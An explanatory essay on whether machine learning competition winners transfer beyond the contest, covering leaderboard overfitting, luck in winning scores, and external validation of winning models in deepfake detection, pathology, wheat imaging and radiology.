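# Do machine learning competitions produce methods that transfer beyond the contest?

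## What is a machine learning competition, and what would count as transfer?

In a machine learning competition, also called a contest or challenge, many teams work on the same task and an organiser ranks them all by the same score or the same judges. Machine learning means building programs that learn patterns from data, so the task is usually prediction. The teams get examples with the right answers, build a program that learns from them, and then supply answers for examples they have not seen. Tasks range from naming the object in a photograph to forecasting magnetic storms. A benchmark is a similar test with no closing date, and many contests become benchmarks once the prizes are gone.

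*Academic Competitions*, by Escalante and Kruchinina, starts its history of contests with the Longitude Act of 1714, under which the British government offered a large prize for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Regular contests in text retrieval, data mining and robot football began in the 1990s, and a 2003 contest on feature selection (choosing which measurements a model should use) was among the first in machine learning to keep the test data from the entrants. Most contests now run on commercial or academic web platforms. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*, counted 367 contests in 2023 that had meaningful prize money or a link to a conference, and 317 of them used such a platform. The largest platform, Kaggle, belongs to Google and has over 16 million registered users.

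A contest score measures how well an entry does on the contest's own task. Transfer means that the winning entry, or some part of it, is also useful on other data, tasks or systems, as sponsors and researchers often hope it will be. An entry can also score well through task-specific engineering, which is work that raises the score by using facts about the task, its data or its metric, and that doesn't help anywhere else.

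### How a contest runs

Before the launch, the organiser chooses the question, gathers the data and splits it into a training set and a test set. Everyone receives the training set with its answers, but the organiser withholds the answers to the test set. The organiser also picks a metric, the formula that turns a team's answers into a score. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises having one main question and one metric for it, and warns that a careless metric will favour the wrong thing. A plain error rate, for instance, gives the same weight to sending a sick patient home and calling a healthy one back for another exam. The paper also advises organisers to try a simple method first, to check that the task is neither trivial nor hopeless. That method, or a better standard one, is the baseline for measuring an entry's improvement.

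During a contest, teams submit entries, and the platform scores them and ranks the teams on a leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the test set, so a team with enough submissions can tune its entry to that set. Contests usually address this with two leaderboards. The public one shows scores during the contest, and the private one, computed on test data whose results stay hidden until the end, decides the winners. The host chooses how much of the answer file counts towards each, according to Google's guide for people who host contests on Kaggle. According to a Kaggle handbook published by Packt, the split is usually random, except in forecasting contests, where it is by date.

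Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, describe an entrant who tested the system with a script that resubmitted slightly altered versions of one entry five times a day, the most the platform allowed. The entrant took first place on the public leaderboard through a lucky fluctuation but came seventh on the private leaderboard.

Prizes vary widely. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that improved on its in-house film recommendation system by about 10%, while a contest on methods for analysing clinical trials offered $30,000 for first place and $15,000 for second. Academic contests may offer travel grants or co-authorship of a paper, and some entrants enter mainly to find a job.

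What a team submits also differs between contests, and this matters for transfer. In the simplest contests, teams submit a file of predictions. The organiser never sees the program that made them, and Marot and colleagues note that the organiser can oblige only teams claiming a prize to hand over their software afterwards. In a code contest, the team submits the program itself, and the organiser runs it on data the team has never seen. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens point out that the organiser can then cap the computing budget and check the entry against the rules, and that entrants know less about the test examples and so have less to tune to. In a third kind of contest, the team submits an agent, a program that takes actions in a simulated environment such as a game. The environment replaces the dataset, and the score depends on how well the agent does there. Agents take more computing to score,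 and the amount is harder to predict because the length of a run can depend on how well the agent does. Other contests have no scoring formula, and a panel of judges reads reports or tries out prototypes.

### Why people expect contests to drive progress

The main argument is called the common task framework, a term from the linguist Mark Liberman that the statistician David Donoho popularized. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens repeat Donoho's three ingredients: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors who share the task of inferring a prediction rule from it, and a referee that automatically scores each rule on test data that competitors cannot access.

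Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recall in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that in 1966 two leading AI researchers assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After two decades of such unmet promises, DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded much of the work, adopted the common task framework in the late 1980s to replace grand claims with concrete problems and hidden test data.

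There are reasons to think this should speed up progress. Researchers who choose their own data and metric tend to favor their own methods, even unintentionally. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this bias the "self-assessment trap", and an outside referee removes it. With a single score, everyone can also see quickly whether a change helped, so small improvements from many groups can accumulate. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), scores on a common task seem to improve at a steady percentage rate until the task is "solved" and the field moves to a harder one.

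Entrants in some competitions have made large advances. In the ImageNet challenge, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The AI system AlphaFold showed its accuracy at CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that has run every two years since 1994, and two of its developers shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024.

Donoho (2023) has since made a narrower case in *Data Science at the Singularity*, crediting the speed of recent AI research to the combination of sharing data, sharing code, and competing on common problems. Without shared code, as in the Netflix contest, nobody else can inspect the winning method or build on it. The method might be a set of random tweaks that won a close contest by luck. "Competitions don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge", Donoho writes; a community has to go through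 the entries and pick out what is worth keeping.

This argument is about how fast a field improves on a task, and its best examples come from tasks that a field worked on for years, with each round starting from the results of the last. Even if the argument is entirely right, a particular winning entry may still be of no use to anyone working on something else.

### What an entry can leave behind

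"The winning entry" can mean several things, and what happens to them after the contest can differ widely. In *Life beyond the leaderboard*, Lipstein gives a good range of cases from DrivenData, a contest platform he co-founded. The cases are successes chosen by an organiser, so they show what can happen but not how often. Lipstein says that sometimes nothing happens afterwards, and Marot and colleagues write that many challenges "shine briefly and are then forgotten".

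The most literal thing a contest can leave behind is a trained model, meaning the program together with what it learned from the contest data. After a contest on forecasting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, the US agency NOAA worked with one of the winners to combine the top two models into an ensemble, which merges their predictions into one. NOAA now publishes the ensemble's forecasts in real time. After a contest on spotting spacecraft in images, NASA put the second-placed model on a small satellite. In both cases, the organisers had designed the contest around the job the model went on to do.

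In another kind of transfer, the trained model itself may be useless elsewhere, but the method works when others retrain it on new data. For example, the winning method in a contest to recognise individual beluga whales from overhead photographs later worked for dolphins and lions too.

People can also take a single component or idea from an entry and use it in otherwise very different systems. Dropout, for example, spread through ImageNet. It switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

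The last kind is a by-product, such as a dataset, a simulated environment or a scoring tool. The US standards agency NIST and a partner turned two rounds of a data-privacy contest into a standard package for testing privacy software. By-products can easily stay in use longer than any entry. However, they come mostly from the organiser's work and would exist whoever had won, so they are a reason to run contests, but not evidence about whether winning methods are general.

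### Four tests of transfer

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a useful way to order the evidence. Drawing on the theory of psychological testing, which studies what can be inferred from a test score, they point out that stronger inferences need more assumptions. Applying this idea to contests gives four tests, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest form of transfer is to new examples from the same source, gathered in the same way. An entry that fails on these has not solved the contest's own problem. A contest score is an average over the test set, and it estimates the average over all such examples if the test set is independent of the model, drawn at random from one unchanging source, and large enough.

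The next kind of transfer is to data from a different source for the same task, such as scans from another hospital or photographs from another type of camera. A difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

The third test evaluates the method rather than the finished model. Someone retrains it on another task and compares it with the baseline, retrained with equal care. The result depends heavily on which task they choose, as studies of ImageNet show. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work in which six well-known learning algorithms that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them afresh on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to it. They also cite a 2019 comparison of 16 ImageNet models whose ranking carried over almost perfectly to other standard image benchmarks. In *Does progress on ImageNet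 transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical jobs, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several of these, a better ImageNet score did not reliably mean a better result. Success on another task is therefore weaker evidence of transfer when that task is a similar benchmark.

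Adoption by people outside the contest is the strongest test of transfer, because they have their own problems and alternatives and no reason to favour a winning method that does not help them. It is also the least controlled test, since people also adopt methods because they are fashionable or convenient.

These tests do not quite form a single scale, because a trained model can fail badly at a second hospital while the method behind it does very well once someone retrains it there. The first two tests can apply to a trained model, which can also find users, but the third is for methods and components.

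### The share of the gain kept

Raw scores are a poor guide to transfer, because they move with the difficulty of the data. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, yet their ranking stayed the same. What matters is whether the winner's lead over the baseline survives. A simple measure of this is the share of the gain kept:

share of the gain kept = (winner − baseline, outside the contest) ÷ (winner − baseline, inside the contest)

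Suppose the baseline gets 70% of the answers right in a contest and the winning method gets 80%. On another task, the baseline gets 60% and the winning method gets 63%. The winning method's advantage is 10 points in the contest and 3 points on the other task, so 30% of it transferred. A figure of 100% would mean that all of the advantage transferred, zero would mean that none of it did, and a negative figure would mean that the baseline did better on the other task.

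The ratio can mislead in several ways. It makes little sense when the two scores use different metrics, since a point on one scale may not be worth the same as a point on the other. Under the official ImageNet metric, a model makes five guesses per picture and is counted right if any of them matches the label, however wrong the other four are. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gains between models shrank when experts relabelled the pictures so that one picture could have several correct labels.

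The ratio can also mislead when scores are near the ceiling. The best methods read the handwritten digits of MNIST, an old benchmark, with about 99.87% accuracy, so a new method can add at most about 0.13 points there. Less extreme cases can mislead too. The winner above removed a third of the baseline's errors (from 30% to 20%). If it also removed a third of the errors on an easy task where the baseline scores 97%, it would reach 98%, but by the ratio it would have kept only 10% of its gain. Near the ceiling, it is better to compare the fraction of errors removed.

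The ratio is also unreliable when the gain inside the contest is small. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting lay-offs was 0.03, which leaves hardly any gain to keep. Even in the worked example, an uncertainty of one point either way in the outside result means the share kept could be between 20% and 40%. The measured gain inside the contest may also be a little too high, since the winner is the best of many noisy scores and probably had some luck.

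### The problem of credit

Suppose that a technique from a winning entry is in general use five years later. The entrants may have invented it for the contest. They may have taken a little-known technique and won with it in front of a large audience. Or they may have used something that was already spreading and would have spread anyway. Adoption alone doesn't show which of these happened, and the contest deserves credit for the technique itself only in the first case.

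The beluga contest seems to belong at least partly to the third type, because its winners built on techniques from face recognition. ImageNet is closer to the second. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals there by about 11 percentage points, and most of the field soon switched to networks of that kind, which had existed for years. Escalante and Kruchinina, who are enthusiastic about contests, say that the challenge did not itself provoke the advances in its later rounds either, and call it a catalyst and a test bed. Their wording about other contests is ambiguous. They list methods that "arose in the context of" automated machine learning contests, which could mean any of the three types.

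Donoho goes further and doubts that AlexNet's success is strong evidence for its particular design. Donoho argues that other designs, which require less computation and are easier to explain, could have produced the same jump in 2012, and that if one of them had been entered, the money and talent that went into neural networks might have gone into improving that design instead. This is hard to test because matching a 2012 result with ten years of hindsight is easier than getting it in 2012. But if Donoho is even partly right, a method's wide adoption reflects the attention that follows a famous win as well as the method's merit.

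The same problem arises within a single entry. Escalante and colleagues quote Frank Hutter, a machine learning researcher who has entered and organised contests, on why it is often unclear what made the winner win. Teams work on the input features, pretraining, settings and ensemble all at once, and each of these can bring a substantial improvement. Among skilled teams, the one with the most people and drive often comes first. To find out which part was responsible, someone has to rerun the entry with one part removed at a time. Finding out whether the contest produced that part means checking when it first appeared and where its later users say they got it.

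## Do winning scores hold up on new data of the same kind?

A winning score can overstate how well a method performs even on new examples from the contest's own source, which is the weakest test of transfer. One cause is tuning to the public leaderboard, which the private leaderboard mostly corrects. The other is luck, which a private leaderboard does not remove because the winning score is the highest of many noisy scores.

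### Fitting the public leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose every answer is yes or no. A team submits a few hundred files of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer for each example. Each file it kept matches the hidden public test answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 random files and 4,000 public test cases, the combined file should get about 57% of the public cases right, but only about 50% of the private ones. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the public score kept improving with more submissions while the private score stayed near 50%.

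An entry overfits when it fits the quirks of particular examples instead of the task. Even an honest team can overfit mildly by keeping every change that happens to raise its public score. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written by an entrant in a Kaggle contest on logic puzzles, gives an example. The entrant's best submission on the private leaderboard scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public one. The submission with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private one, so anyone choosing by public score would have kept the worse of the two. For similar reasons, *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI agents with past Kaggle entrants, uses only the private leaderboards.

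Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a team learns from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a certain margin, and otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, a team's score can improve at most 100 times, however many files it submits, so the team has little chance to exploit random fluctuations. With *k* submissions and *n* public cases, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so thousands of extra submissions add little error. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved on this with a randomised version. The protection weakens if one entrant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder then requires test data in proportion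 to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The rankings barely changed, so the Ladder did no harm, but the contest also had little overfitting to prevent.

A private test set needs similar protection if organisers keep reporting scores on it. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest to solve abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

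### The luckiest of many entries

Now suppose that nobody tunes to the test set. A thousand teams each submit one entry, every entry is truly 80% accurate, and the test set has 1,000 cases. The standard error of a score, which is roughly its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores should be a little over three standard errors above the average. So the winner will probably score about 84%, despite being no better than the other entries, and then drop back to about 80% on new data.

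The excess shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test cases:

| Test cases | Standard error of one score | Expected excess of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | about 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | about 4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | about 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.13 points | about 0.4 points |

The number of entries matters much less. With 100 entries instead of 1,000, the winner's excess on 1,000 cases would still be about 3 points.

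Luck can also keep a better entry from winning. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, consider a contest with 3,000 test cases and 1,000 entries, each with a true accuracy of 90%. The top score should be about 91.7%. A new entry with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be better than all of them, but would have only a 10% chance of matching that score.

These calculations assume, unrealistically, that entries make their mistakes independently. Teams share training data and often start from the same pretrained models, so they tend to fail on the same cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When errors overlap like this, an easy test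 set raises all the scores together, and luck gives any one entry less of an advantage over the rest.

If every pair of entries has the same correlation ρ between its errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the expected excess shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − ρ). Møllersen and Holsbø calculate a correlation of about 0.36 from the ImageNet figures, which would only cut the 4-point excess to a little over 3 points. A correlation of 0.9 would cut it to about 1.3 points. Real entries also differ in true quality, so fewer of them have a realistic chance of winning. When Møllersen and Holsbø allowed for both effects in their example with 3,000 cases, the excess fell from 1.7 points to 1.0.

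They also tried to estimate how much luck affected scores in real contests. In a Kaggle contest on obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases, the top score was 91.2%. They put the best entry's true accuracy at about 90.5%, and around a quarter of the teams had scored higher than that on the leaderboard. The correction is rough, and luck doesn't explain every win. In a contest on cassava leaf diseases, the winner scored 91.3% on about 15,000 images and the runner-up 90.4%, a lead that luck is unlikely to explain.

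The total number of test cases can be misleading. A contest on melanoma, a skin cancer, had 7,687 test images, but fewer than 2% showed a melanoma, so the score depended heavily on roughly 130 images. The winner scored 0.949 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Møllersen and Holsbø's corrected estimate for the best entry is 0.899, but they note that they probably corrected too much because they assumed independent errors.

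### Public and private scores in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on how much this matters in practice. It compares public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, in which entrants sort examples into categories, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The comparison was meant to detect overfitting, but it also picks up luck on the public test set. An entry may rank near the top of the public leaderboard because of tuning or luck, and either way its private score should be lower.

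They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored on plain accuracy. In all but one, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. This was true even of a vote-prediction contest with more than 35,000 submissions. The fit was a little worse among the top 10% of submissions by public score. Their public scores were about a point too high in a contest on predicting which insurance customers would buy, and slightly too low in a speech recognition contest.

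Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how large the gaps would be if each entry's mistakes had been divided at random between the two test sets. Many gaps were larger than that, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But the gaps were small, and with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Five of the 34 contests had much larger average drops, and all five had something unusual about their test data. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, with 90 public cases in one and private sets of 209 and 100 in the other two. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

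For the other 86 contests, which used other metrics, they had to judge mostly from plots because Kaggle had not released scores for individual predictions. The results looked similar. They did not study contests on predicting quantities, such as sales or prices, and scores held up badly in some of these. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers a wider range of contests, reports that public and private scores differ by 5–10% on average, but by far more in a few. In the M5 contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by between 1.02 and 1.05 because that suited the public period. Sales did not rise as expected in the private period, and these teams fell in the ranking. Because the public and private data covered different dates, part of this fall came from a change in the data rather than from overfitting.

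### Are winners just lucky?

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, in *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, thinks that hidden test data give false reassurance. Suppose 100 people each flip a fair coin ten times. About five of them will get eight or more heads, and each of those five, seeing only their own flips, will have statistically significant evidence that their coin is biased. Likewise, limiting each team to one submission stops it from picking its luckiest model, but the luckiest team can still win, which Oakden-Rayner calls "overfitting of the crowds".

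In a contest on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, the top two entries differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oakden-Rayner calculated that it would take 920,000 test cases to show that such a difference was real, and the contest had at most 3,200. After a correction for the number of entries, the winner could be distinguished only from entries in about 192nd place or lower. The cut-off was 30th place in a pneumonia contest with 3,000 test images, and 56th in a contest with 207 X-rays.

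Oakden-Rayner has since said that these statistics are only illustrative and are wrong in detail. One problem is that they seem to treat any two entries as if they had been tested on different patients. When two entries are tested on the same cases and make similar mistakes, comparing them case by case is much more precise. Suppose two entries score 80% and 81% on 3,000 cases. If each was tested on a separate set of patients, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. If they were tested on the same patients, and were both right or both wrong on 95% of them, it would be about 0.4 points, and a one-point lead would be fairly good evidence that the higher-scoring entry is better.

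Some contests can therefore identify a best entry. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021) estimated a 93% chance that the winner of a Kaggle contest on cell images, with about 15,000 private test cases, was truly the best entry. The order from fourth place down was quite uncertain. The photo-quality contest was less decisive. Blum and Hardt compared the public top ten case by case on the 8,400 private cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish the leader from only two of the other nine.

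Oakden-Rayner is right that first place often means little, but the winning model may still be useful by Oakden-Rayner's own definition, which is that it works on unseen cases of the task it was trained for. If the winner is indistinguishable from the entry in 30th place, there may be thirty good models. The Roelofs data suggest that this is usually the case when the test set is large, because entries that did better on the public leaderboard generally did better on the private one too. The newer ImageNet models also kept their lead when researchers rebuilt the test set, which is evidence against Oakden-Rayner's suspicion that the gains of the mid-2010s were crowd overfitting.

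A further claim, that contests don't reveal which techniques are good, is better supported. A narrow win is weak evidence that the winning technique is better than the one it beat, even if both are far better than the baseline.

### Small medical test sets

The Roelofs data are less reassuring about medicine, where test sets are often small. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight Kaggle contests on medical images. For each, they compared the winner's margin over the entry at the top-10% mark with the noise of the test, measured as the spread, across entries, in the difference between public and private scores.

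In five contests, including ones on lung cancer, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain, the noise was larger than the winner's margin. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores dropped by more than the winner's margin between the public and private test sets. Only two winners, in contests on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves, had a margin larger than the noise. The measure probably overstates the noise in the final ranking somewhat, because it includes noise from the public test set. But the margin is measured against an entry that a tenth of the field matched or beat, so the winner's margin over second place would be even harder to tell from noise.

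One of the five, a contest on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans, is an extreme case. According to *Cross-validation failure* (2017), the contest had 30 people in the public test set and 28 in the private one. With 28 people, the standard error of an 80% score is about 7.6 points, so a ranking of good entries would be close to random.

### How large a test set is large enough?

With a few hundred test cases or fewer, most of Oakden-Rayner's criticism stands. The winning score can easily be several points too high, and the order of the leading entries is mostly luck. With a few thousand cases, the top score may still be a point or two too high. The leading group is probably better than the baseline if it leads by much more than that, but the order within the group is doubtful. Above about 10,000 cases, scores in classification contests have generally held up to within about a point,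 and a clear winner can actually be better than the other entries, although close finishes remain uncertain. These sizes assume a random split and count only independent cases, so many scans of one patient count for little more than one. For a rare disease, the number of sick patients matters most.

How much luck in the winning score matters for transfer also depends on the size of the gain. Suppose the baseline scores 70% and the winner 80%. If 4 points of that gain are luck, the winner will keep 60% of it on new data of the same kind, but if 0.4 points are luck, it will keep 96%. A large test set can't show whether the gain would hold up on data from another source, such as a different hospital.

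## Do winning models work on data from other places?

Some winning models work almost as well on data from other places as they did in the contest, while others do little better than guessing. A private leaderboard usually can't show which models will transfer, because its test data normally come from the same source as the training data. A model can therefore score well by using cues that exist only in that source.

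Suppose two hospitals supply the X-rays for a contest, and one of them treats most of the serious cases. If that hospital's machine leaves a faint mark in the corner of every picture, a model can predict illness from the mark instead of the lungs. This works just as well on the private test set, which contains the same marks. At a third hospital, where the X-rays have no mark, the model loses the accuracy it gained this way. The close match that Roelofs and colleagues found between public and private scores is therefore weak evidence against this kind of failure.

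### Deepfakes from a studio and from the internet

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and several partners launched in 2019, is unusual because its private test set included data from elsewhere. Its 2,114 teams built programs to spot deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has swapped one person's face for another's. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set of about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors. The organisers had swapped the faces in 100,000 of them. The 4,000 clips used for the public leaderboard showed different actors but were made in much the same way. Half of the 10,000 private clips were also made this way, but some had new distortions, such as a filter that puts a dog's features on a face. The other half were real and fake videos from the internet.

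According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy on the public test set was 82.56%, while the winner reached 65.18% on the private test set. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

These figures don't seem to be accuracies in the usual sense. The contest ranked entries by log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 65.18%. This is the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right answer, and the share of videos it classified correctly was probably higher. The same conversion gives separate results for the two halves of the private test set:

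| Final place | Place on public leaderboard | Contest-made videos | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 37 | 83.6% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 84.3% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 82.8% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 17 | 80.6% | 51.6% |

A program that answered "50% likely to be fake" every time would score 50%. On this scale, the winner kept about 5% of its advantage over guessing. The top five did about as well on new clips from the contest's own source as the best public entry had, so nearly all of the drop in performance came from the internet videos.

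That makes the models look worse than they were, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Dolhansky and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked videos from least to most suspicious. The best result on internet videos was 0.734, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models could therefore distinguish real deepfakes from genuine videos better than chance, but the probabilities they gave were too extreme.

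Dolhansky and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that a model trained only on the contest data can generalise to real deepfakes, noting that across all submissions, entries that did well on contest-made videos tended to do well on internet videos too. But about 40% of the submissions had a worse log loss than a constant 50% guess, so the correlation could arise just because working entries beat broken ones on both kinds of video. The correlation doesn't show that contest scores can identify the best of the good entries. *DFGC 2021* (2021), on a later deepfake contest, reports almost no relationship between an entry's contest score and its score on two other collections of deepfakes, with correlations of about 0.07 and 0.19.

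### Biopsies from other laboratories

The PANDA challenge of 2020 went much better. Its entrants wrote programs to grade cancer in prostate biopsies, which are small tissue samples. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, report that 1,010 teams took part. The teams trained on 10,616 biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish centre, and the final ranking used 545 more from the same centres. Afterwards the organisers chose 15 teams from the top 30 and ran their programs unchanged on 741 American biopsies and 330 from a hospital in Stockholm, which other laboratories had prepared and scanned.

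The main measure was agreement with specialist pathologists, scored so that 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The average was 0.931 on the contest's own test set, 0.862 on the American biopsies and 0.868 on the Stockholm ones. The programs kept about 93% of their above-chance agreement on the American biopsies, which a panel of six American and Canadian specialists had graded. The Stockholm result is weaker evidence, because the pathologist who graded all of those biopsies had also graded the Swedish training data.

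Chance is an easy baseline, however. Bulten and colleagues also compared the programs with general pathologists, who are not prostate specialists. On 70 Dutch biopsies, the programs scored 0.876 and the pathologists 0.765. On 237 American biopsies, the programs scored 0.828 and a different group of pathologists scored 0.820. The programs' lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.01. Part of that drop may be because the American pathologists were better, or because 70 biopsies is a small sample, but it shows that how much of their advantage the programs keep on new data depends heavily on the baseline.

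The high average also hides a large increase in false positives. A program that Bulten and colleagues picked as typical wrongly flagged about 7% of the benign biopsies in the contest's test set as cancer, but 16% of those from Stockholm and 25% of those from the United States. It still caught about 98% or 99% of the cancers. In the comparison with American pathologists, the programs missed 1.9% of cancers on average and the pathologists missed 7.3%, but the typical pathologist wrongly flagged only 5% of benign biopsies.

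Bulten and colleagues think that badly placed cut-offs are part of the reason. A program calls a biopsy cancerous when its score passes a cut-off, and the teams had chosen their cut-offs using biopsies from the two original centres. The remedy would be to recalibrate the program on a sample from each new site, but this probably wouldn't fix everything. A cut-off that is merely too low produces more false alarms but also catches more cancers, whereas the typical program caught slightly fewer cancers in the American set (98.6%, down from 99.7%). Recalibration may also not be allowed, because according to *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, regulations require developers to freeze the parameters of clinical-grade tools.

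A later test used more varied biopsy images collected by crowdsourcing. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Gleason Grading Algorithms "in the Wild"* (2024) compared five top-ranked PANDA programs and two commercial ones with ten pathologists. Agreement between a program and a pathologist ranged from 0.617 to 0.900, compared with 0.777 to 0.916 between two pathologists. The commercial programs did at least as well as the contest ones.

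### When one source dominates the score

The organisers of the Global Wheat Challenge tried to reward generalisation directly. Entrants had to find every wheat head, the part of the plant that carries the grain, in photographs of fields. This would help researchers estimate yields. The training photographs came from five institutions in Europe and Canada, and the test photographs from Asia and Australia. A model that relied on the look of European and Canadian fields should therefore have done badly.

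David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, found a flaw in the scoring. The contest averaged scores over all test photographs, and about three quarters of them came from one University of Tokyo collection. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on 1,000 photographs from one source and 0.30 on 20 from another. Its average over all photographs is 0.69, which hides the poor result on the second source. If each source counts equally, its average is 0.50.

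When David and colleagues recalculated the results giving each source equal weight, the second-placed entry moved to first, the ninth moved to second, and the winner dropped to third. The entry originally in third place fell below 100th. Most of the entries they examined had scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on the original metric, but on the new one they ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

Some of this reshuffling may be noise. The top three entries had been within 0.006 of each other, and one test source with only 20 photographs now counted as much as Tokyo, which had roughly 1,000. But noise is unlikely to explain all of a fall from third place to below 100th.

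David and colleagues then tested the entry that came first on the new metric on collections added after the contest, including photographs from Mexico, Norway and Sudan. Although this entry had the best average across the contest's test sources, on the new collections it beat the baseline, a standard object detector, by only 0.05 on average and did better on just 16 of 27.

All three winners used pseudo-labelling, which may have contributed to this. In pseudo-labelling, a program makes predictions on the test photographs, then trains on those predictions as if they were correct labels. The entrants never saw the photographs, but their programs could still adapt to them. Some of the benefit probably applied only to the fields in those photographs. Someone with photographs of other fields could run the same procedure on them, so the method may transfer better than the finished model.

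The winners also credited their ways of altering the training pictures. All three used Mixup, which blends two photographs into one. When David and colleagues added Mixup to a standard detector, its score, with each source weighted equally, fell from 0.453 to 0.367, while simpler alterations raised it to 0.498. They applied Mixup more often than the winning entry had, so this doesn't prove that it hurt the winners. But the winners' use of Mixup is poor evidence that it helps a model work on pictures from new fields.

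### Recent tests in hospitals

Two recent studies of medical contests are fairly encouraging. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested the model that came second in a 2020 contest to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It scored 0.94 on CT scans of 1,038 patients at a hospital in Dresden, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Its developer originally reported 0.89.

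The model found 411 of the 511 embolisms, including every one in the central arteries. It flagged only 17 of the 527 scans labelled as clear, and when the researchers rechecked those 17, they found clots in five. It did much worse on small clots confined to the outermost branches, missing 45 of 72. The contest hadn't covered these, so the model had not been trained to find them.

The score in Dresden may be higher partly because Hahlbohm and colleagues left out scans whose original reports were ambiguous, which were probably harder than average. The result is still good evidence that the model did not rely mainly on cues specific to the contest's scans. The paper also cites a 2024 test in which the contest's winning model scored up to 0.96 on outside data. These models may transfer better than most, since a review cited in the paper found that 81% of radiology algorithms did worse on outside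 data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on the same scale.

A larger study shows how much results can vary from one hospital to another. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 contest models for outlining brain tumours to 32 institutions on six continents, 24 of which had supplied no training data. Each model was scored on the overlap between its outline and an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The top-ranked model, built on nnU-Net, a method retrained for each task, had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. The average overlap between experts outlining the same tumours is about 0.83.

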